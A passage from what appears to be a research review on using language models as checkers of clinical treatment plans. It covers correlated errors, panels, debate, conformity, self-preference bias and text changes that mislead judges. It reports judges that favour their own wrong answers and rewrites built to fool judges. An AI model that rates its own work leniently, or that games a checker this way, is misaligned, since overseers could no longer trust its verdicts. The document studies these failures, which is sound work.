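Much of the conflict comes from what each study compares. Gorbett and colleagues compared a different model from the same family with one from another family. A clinic deciding whether to add a second model often compares it with asking the same model again, which produces much more closely correlated errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a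 similar gap for rough numerical estimates. Across four question sets, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 within one model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between models. Errors were not measurably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

If each model is wrong on 20% of claims, the formula implies that both are wrong on 16.8% of claims at a correlation of 0.80 and on 10.7% at 0.42. Using a different model instead of repeating the same one therefore lowers the shared error rate by about six percentage points. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as in the family comparison, lowers it by only 1.6 points, and a slightly less accurate checker can cancel that out.

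Chen's experiment supports this explanation. Teams of three different but similarly accurate models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models differed in quality, the weaker ones could outvote the strongest, and the average team did worse than its best member. Teams that mix models from different vendors for clinical diagnosis face the same risk. On one set of cases in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), mixing vendors corrected some diagnoses, but these gains were offset by cases in which Gemini and Claude overruled a correct OpenAI model.

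Choosing models that make different errors can bring a small gain beyond choosing them for accuracy alone. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selected teams of three from 11 small open models. Random teams answered about 71.9% of questions correctly, teams chosen for accuracy alone 74.7%, and teams chosen for both accuracy and different errors 75.5%.

Studies also count shared errors differently. Tan and colleagues reported that a Llama model consistently repeated a Qwen model's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. Kim and colleagues' figure is much higher, at 60%, but it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan's figure includes questions that Llama got right, and it counts an error as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample. Tan's approach is closer to what a clinic needs, because a useful checker is right when the generator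 is wrong, but it leaves out errors that Llama repeated only some of the time.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes. If many websites recommend ibuprofen for a sore knee without mentioning kidneys, models from different companies may learn the same incomplete advice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites studies showing that models repeat factual errors from their training text, and that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. These studies explain how one model acquires an error, but they don't measure how much of the correlation between models comes from shared text. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate data and compare their mistakes. Kim and Goel's teams instead compared existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

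Goel and colleagues made preliminary checks on why stronger models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make models more diverse. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty didn't explain the trend. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' finding that, on HELM, difficulty could explain most of the correlation itself.

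Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, because two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this by removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious keys. The average error the models shared on each question changed by only about 5%, so bad keys were not the main cause in that study.

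Ding tested whether the order of the answers matters. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, both chose option D less often than they should have, even after Ding shuffled the options. Two models with this bias will avoid the same correct answers. Treatment plans aren't multiple choice, so some of the shared mistakes on leaderboards may not carry over to medical advice.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared errors. Chen asked a large group of models 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, each question had at least one model that got it right. Without them, every model failed on 10 of the 79. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, because some model in a large group is likely to pick the right letter by chance. Models writing a treatment plan have no answer options to guess from.

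The tendency to answer yes is the cause a clinic can most easily change. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the models' written verdicts had a false-agreement rate of 30.2% when a claim passed if the probability of "yes" was above one half. The rate fell to 13.3% when the researchers raised the threshold so that the models accepted only as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. A clinic could also require stronger support before its checker approves a claim, but it would get more false alarms.

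## Do panels and debates beat one good checker?

If one checker shares some of the generator's mistakes, the clinic could add more checkers. They could vote on each recommendation as a panel, or debate it by responding to each other's views before they vote. Either option costs several times as much as one checker, so it has to beat the best single checker available, or at least a simpler way of spending the same money.

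### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number $k$ of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability $p$, and they vote independently. The majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the jury grows. With $p = 0.7$, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. If $p$ is below one half, a majority is right less often than a single voter. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

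All of this depends on the checkers being independent. If nine checkers always give the same verdict on the ibuprofen, their nine votes are worth no more than one. Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of where.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose every judge's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\varphi$ (the error correlation from the last section, averaged over all pairs). The average of $k$ judges' errors then has variance

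$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr].$$

The average of $n$ independent judges' errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 9/4.128$, or 2.18. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\varphi$, which here is about 2.6.

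| Judges | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding judges. At 0.20, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 votes.

### Nine judges on three datasets

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 by testing nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and counted as correct the answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

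| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The panel tied with its best member on MNLI and scored below it on the other two. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates its score, but luck is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point lead.

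Some members made the panel worse. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

A clinic that accepted every unanimous verdict from a panel could still accept wrong answers. On MNLI, the nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98% of the items they agreed on. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

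More complex ways of combining the judges' votes didn't help much. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and also tried Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The best stable result raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. A method that weighted judges by their error correlations closed 21% of the gap on a separate set of preference judgments, but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

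Part of that gap may exist because some questions are simply hard, an objection Jo and colleagues raised about correlated errors in general. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. But a question that people find easy can still be hard for every model, so this adjustment is probably too small. The labels are also debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. These objections don't affect the comparison with the best single judge, which is the comparison a clinic needs.

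Newer models gave similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three tasks. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Comparing the spread of the panel's answers with that of human answers gives higher figures, from 2.3 to 6.5 depending on the method, so "two votes" applies to right-or-wrong verdicts and not to every use of a panel.

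Choosing panel members well helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the new models were individually weaker, because the models they replaced had mostly duplicated the others. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

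### Why panels looked better in 2024

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for panels. At the time, researchers usually had GPT-4 grade other models' answers. The team, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. It also scored different models more evenly. On one dataset, its errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

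Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that the earlier one compared its panel with the average judge. Its main comparison was in fact with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel. The results for each member, given here as Cohen's κ with human graders on three sets of factual questions, show how the panel did against its own best judge:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
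| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but it was only slightly ahead of its best member on two sets and slightly behind on the third. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline. The judges only had to check whether the model's answer matched a reference answer, and Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was bringing in too much outside knowledge. Telling it not to overthink raised its κ on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that a panel can beat a poorly chosen single judge but improves little on a well-chosen one. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same with newer small models. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone.

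To find the best judge, though, a clinic has to test the candidates on labelled cases. The best judge also varies by task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. With 200 labelled recommendations, the score of a checker that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the test would probably detect a checker that is ten points better but not one that is only two points better. A panel, like the ophthalmology councils, is therefore most useful before the clinic has run such a test.

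### Would a different kind of checker help?

If language models make the same mistakes, a checker that works differently might not. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The comparison used nine sets of human-graded work, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies to health questions.

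The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But the language models usually shared the decision models' most confident errors, judging by the top 12 from each of the seven sets graded on a scale. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), when independent errors would have produced about half. They matched the Decider's wrong answers in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

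Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Where several people had graded the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about. The judges also shared the same grading criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human graders followed. These explanations are less likely to apply to a hard fact like the kidney warning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a checker with a different design makes different mistakes.

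The overlap also limits *cascades*, in which a cheap checker decides the cases it is confident about and escalates the rest to a stronger one. A cascade improves on the stronger checker's accuracy only when the cheap one keeps a case and gets it right, and the stronger one would have got it wrong. There were few such cases when Jev was the first checker. No cascade that escalated to the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers set the confidence threshold using the test answers. But when the language models graded one criterion at a time, a cascade could match the best of them for less than half the cost on most of the nine sets. Juries never beat the most accurate judge by a significant margin.

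### Debate compared with a simple vote

In a debate, unlike a panel vote, one model could in principle correct the others with a good argument. Early studies reported that debating models did better than a single model. But a debate produces many answers, and voting among several answers helps even without debate, so debate should be compared with a vote that uses the same number of answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate in *Debate or Vote*. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks and voted either immediately or after two to five rounds of debate.

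| Model | One answer | Vote at once | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting beat debate even though it used a third as many answers as the shortest debate. For Qwen, the lead came entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. The two averaged about the same on the other six benchmarks.

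Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. They describe a model's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. If the total weight is $A$ and the right answer has a share $p$ of it, the model gives that answer with probability $p$. When it reads $n$ answers from its peers, of which $c$ are right, it adds one unit of weight for each, so its new belief is

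$$p' = \frac{Ap + c}{A + n}.$$

If the peers are also right with probability $p$ on average, the expected value of $c$ is $np$, and the expected new belief is $(Ap + np)/(A+n) = p$. A debate can move the models towards the truth or away from it, but on average their belief does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

The proof assumes that models only count answers. A model that followed the arguments and found the right ones more convincing would improve on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which uses different assumptions and gives conditions under which a debate can beat the initial majority. We therefore need experiments to settle whether debate helps.

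The largest recent experiment of this kind, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 open models. It compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
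| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting differed significantly only on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate also needed 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for, because the models reread each other's answers in every round. Debates among three different models still scored 1.04 points lower on average than a vote among nine answers from the same three.

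In the debates, models changed a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse, which is better than the counting model predicts. In mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat for up to five rounds. But taking a simple vote over extra answers improved accuracy at least as much for less money. Most of the models were small, as Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge, and larger ones may argue better.

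Debate does sometimes beat voting when both use the same amount of computation. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product features that the listings didn't state. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate was right 87.91% of the time and a majority vote 86.69%, and the advantage was larger where the clues were harder to read. Ferreira and colleagues also found one arrangement that beat voting, by 2.8 points on academic questions. It was a team of five in which the weakest model took part twice, but they tested so many arrangements that one could easily have won by chance.

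*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to predict from three initial votes which questions deserve a debate. The method could find questions on which a debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help. Debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

The evidence for using debate to check answers is discouraging. When models in *SLMJury* judged whether answers were right or wrong, no debate did better than its strongest member alone. According to Ferreira and colleagues, debate has succeeded most clearly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. A clinic can usually get that benefit more cheaply by giving its checker the patient's record and the drug label.

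### Giving way to the majority

Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven models discussing a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four were right at the start and three wrong, all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63, so a majority vote before the discussion would have given the correct answer. But one plausible but wrong explanation, that the spiders are only heading for the nearest cover, kept coming up. After three rounds the group had settled on the wrong answer, and one model that was initially correct now gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80.

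People do this too. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, volunteers went along with the group on about 32% of the trials in which it unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a baseline for language models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured the effect in 23 open models. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again and told it that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often it switched to that answer.

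| What the model read | General knowledge | Hard science | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sounded certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when only one peer contradicted it. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. Larger models were no more likely to keep their answers than smaller ones. The peers were scripted, and the models had to answer immediately, so a live debate between models that reason first could produce different results.

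A model that is right on only 37% of hard science questions, the average here, has good reason to consider changing its answer when four others agree on a different one. But the four models' answers aren't independent. At Kohli's correlation, they are worth about 1.8 independent votes, so a model that counts them as four will change its answer too easily.

Telling a model to stand firm doesn't solve this, because it then ignores good corrections as well. The strongest published remedy, a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its answer, made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on general knowledge, but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when the peers were right. All five prompts that asked for an immediate answer had a similar tradeoff.

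Only step-by-step reasoning before answering improved both, and only on some questions. In subjects like mathematics and physics, where the models could derive the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more good corrections. Reasoning made no clear difference in subjects that depend on memory. Whether ibuprofen is safe for a woman with kidney disease is mostly a matter of memory, so a checker needs the drug label to have a sound reason for keeping its answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking facts up would help in such cases, though they haven't tested it. If the clinic uses several checkers, each should consult the label and record its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts.

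## Does a checker judge other models' work fairly?

A checker's verdict should depend only on what a plan recommends, but it can also depend on which model wrote the plan and how the plan sounds. The best-known problem is self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above equally good text from another source.

In fresh-context review, self-preference may make the checker too lenient with the ibuprofen recommendation. In cross-verification, if the checker compares the generator's plan with one of its own, self-preference may lead it to reject a sound plan in favour of a worse one.

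### Three explanations for self-preference

Researchers noticed in 2023 that language models tend to favour their own writing when judging it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tried to explain this tendency in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose the better of two summaries of a news article, one of which the model had written. All three favoured their own summaries. They also recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time.

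To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries rose as their recognition improved. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the one with their own label, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

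Another explanation is that judges might favour any text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable. A model's own text tends to qualify because the model writes what it considers probable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on nine open models that checked code. Even among the texts each judge found most predictable, judges wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures, so predictability doesn't explain all of the bias. Recognition was a better explanation, as the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it didn't recognise.

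The remaining explanation is that the checker can't tell which answer is correct. If it wrongly rates ibuprofen as safe for the woman with kidney disease, it will choose its own ibuprofen plan over another model's paracetamol plan. It would choose another model's ibuprofen plan too, so the problem is a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for its own work.

### Replacing the judge's answer with a stand-in

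Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the apparent self-preference comes from this lack of knowledge. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and had the judge choose between the two answers. Then they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model, the stand-in, and had the judge choose again. If $s(a, b)$ is the probability that the judge picks answer $a$ over answer $b$, self-preference is the average of

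$$s(\text{own wrong answer}, \text{right answer}) - s(\text{stand-in's wrong answer}, \text{right answer}).$$

Early studies of self-preference didn't check whether the checker's own answer might be better. Later studies did, but they counted every vote for the checker's own wrong answer as self-preference. Suppose a checker picks its own wrong ibuprofen plan over a correct paracetamol plan 54% of the time, and picks another model's ibuprofen plan over the correct one 34% of the time. The later studies would count all 54 points as self-preference, but only the 20-point difference depends on who wrote the plan.

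Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers and found that votes for the stand-in accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods measured. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%, and only two of 11 judges still had a significant excess. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, seven of 11 judges still had one.

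| Judge | Test | Chose its own wrong answer | Excess over the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

In the MATH500 average, judges that preferred the stand-in's answer count as reductions of more than 100%, which offsets the smaller reductions of judges like Qwen2.5-72B. But that model had only 20 wrong answers to test, so its result is uncertain. The pattern is clearer on MMLU, where the excess grew steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 19.3 for the largest. A clinic that chooses a stronger checker may therefore get one that makes fewer mistakes but favors its own mistakes more.

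The result reversed on the news summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than they chose a stand-in's. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

A stand-in's answer can be just as wrong as the judge's but less persuasive, which would make the judge look biased when it isn't. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

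The 34 points that don't depend on authorship are as dangerous for the patient as the other 20. Hiding the author's identity can't reduce them, because to do that the checker needs better knowledge or the drug label. An earlier paper had recommended having judges reason step by step before they voted, but this gave mixed results and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Judging medical answers

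In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer was good.

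All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B was the least biased, with a difference of 0.32 places. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, which left almost no room for a larger difference.

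In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. It didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation.

These results are consistent with the stand-in test. A model may rank the answer closest to its own opinion first, whoever wrote it, just as a doctor would when ranking treatment plans. Ansari and colleagues didn't use stand-ins, so they can't tell whether a model favoured an answer because it wrote it or because it agreed with it. Their comparison with physicians was also incomplete, so we don't know whether a model or its seven rivals ranked that model's answers more accurately.

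*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judge models with human raters in seven languages. Most judges favoured answers from their own model or model family more than people did, even after the researchers subtracted the extra favour that six unrelated judges showed those answers.

A checker's apparent bias can also depend on whether it scores answers or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It gave low scores in general, so its scores alone would have suggested that it underrated its own answers. A clinic testing a checker for bias should compare how it treats different models' plans rather than look at its scores for one model.

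### Do checklists remove the bias?

A checklist leaves less room for personal preference, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models as judges on three sets of criteria. Software can check answers against IFEval's simple instructions, such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench's tests, which a program must pass. For HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria for medical chat, many of them subjective, the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

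The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. The table shows each judge's error rate on its own answers divided by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
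| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Checklists don't remove self-preference, but the bias was significantly smaller with them than when the same judges compared two answers directly. On IFEval, the ratio was significantly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this was not significantly above 1. On HealthBench, half the judges had a ratio of 1 or less, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of other models.

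GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It so rarely passed other models' faulty code that a few mistakes about its own code produced a large ratio. Some of those mistakes may not reflect favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when checking. On HealthBench, the researchers partly controlled for this by using only criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly gave itself credit 1.46 times as often as it wrongly gave Claude credit.

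In the final HealthBench scores, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, after accounting for its usual leniency, and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. This is a concern for the clinic because failing to tell a patient with a hot knee and fever to seek urgent care would be an emergency referral error.

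More reasoning didn't solve this problem either. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. It probably made fewer mistakes when judging every model's answers, but improved less when judging its own.

### Hiding the author

A clinic can easily remove a model's name from a plan, but this does little by itself. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study evidently favoured their own work even without seeing names. Their self-preference was 1.24 places when authorship was hidden and slightly lower, at 1.15, when it was shown.

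Rewording the text removes more clues to who wrote it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the bias came back when they removed more of the differences in style. This may be because the judges still agreed with the content. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stand-in and found no excess self-preference for two of three judges, which fits that explanation. Rewording medical advice is also risky, because a poorly chosen synonym can change a dose or a warning.

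Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by ensuring that no model wrote any of the text it judged. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a list of 200, and then scored one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

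Self-preference returned when the researchers added authorship labels. Judges scored the same choices 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model". Whether the label was true made no difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and judges rated proposals labelled as their own slightly less feasible.

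This differs from Ansari's result, perhaps because a model is less likely to recognize work as its own from a name like "Claude Opus 5" than from the words "your own". The clinic can address this by changing only the prompt, which should say "Check this treatment plan". It should not say that the plan came from another assistant, which could make the checker harsher, or from the checker itself, which could make it more lenient.

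### Order, length, tone and claimed authority

When a checker compares two plans, their order can affect its choice. In the 2024 study of summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the researchers swapped the order, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Newer models may be more consistent. A checker that reviews one plan at a time avoids the order effect. For comparisons, the usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the two results, while Pombal's team declared a tie if the judge named a different winner each time. Swapping doubles the number of queries and corrects only for order. Ansari and colleagues found the same 1.22 places of self-preference after making that correction.

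A preference for longer answers is harder to correct for. In *PRIMEAPE*, 10 of 12 judges favoured the longer answer more than human raters did. In Ansari's study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can include a warning that a shorter one leaves out.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for features that mislead judges. A large model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to add some appealing feature, such as unusual information, while keeping the answer wrong. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the feature counts as a bias. The judge's explanations of its mistakes suggest further features to try. Across seven small judges, the rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse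 than the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then collected 1,178 of the hardest pairs into a new test, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, and the best of five strong models, Doubao-Seed-1.6, in 20.4%. The test contains only pairs that another model had already judged wrongly whichever answer came first, so these figures show how badly a judge can fail but don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. They also show that swapping the order of the answers does little to prevent this kind of mistake.

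A check by Lai and colleagues suggests that length was the main reason for the extra errors, although they conclude otherwise. On a second set of pairs, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the rewritten answers back to the original length lowered it to 27.9%. Mistral's rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Cutting the answers removed most of the increase, but it may also have removed some of the misleading features. A clinic can't safely shorten plans to equal length, since that might delete the fever warning.

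They also tried retraining the judges on examples with misleading features. This lowered the error rate only slightly, from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama. Retraining on the same data without those features made both models worse, so the method has some value.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested smaller changes that shouldn't affect a score. They asked seven judges to score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without each change. The table gives the average effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without changes was 5.84.

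| Change to the answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Claim that someone has carefully revised it | +0.78 |
| More scholarly wording | +0.17 |
| A few extra phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| "GPT-4:" at the start | +0.01 |
| "GPT-2:" at the start | −0.38 |
| Note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
| Note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

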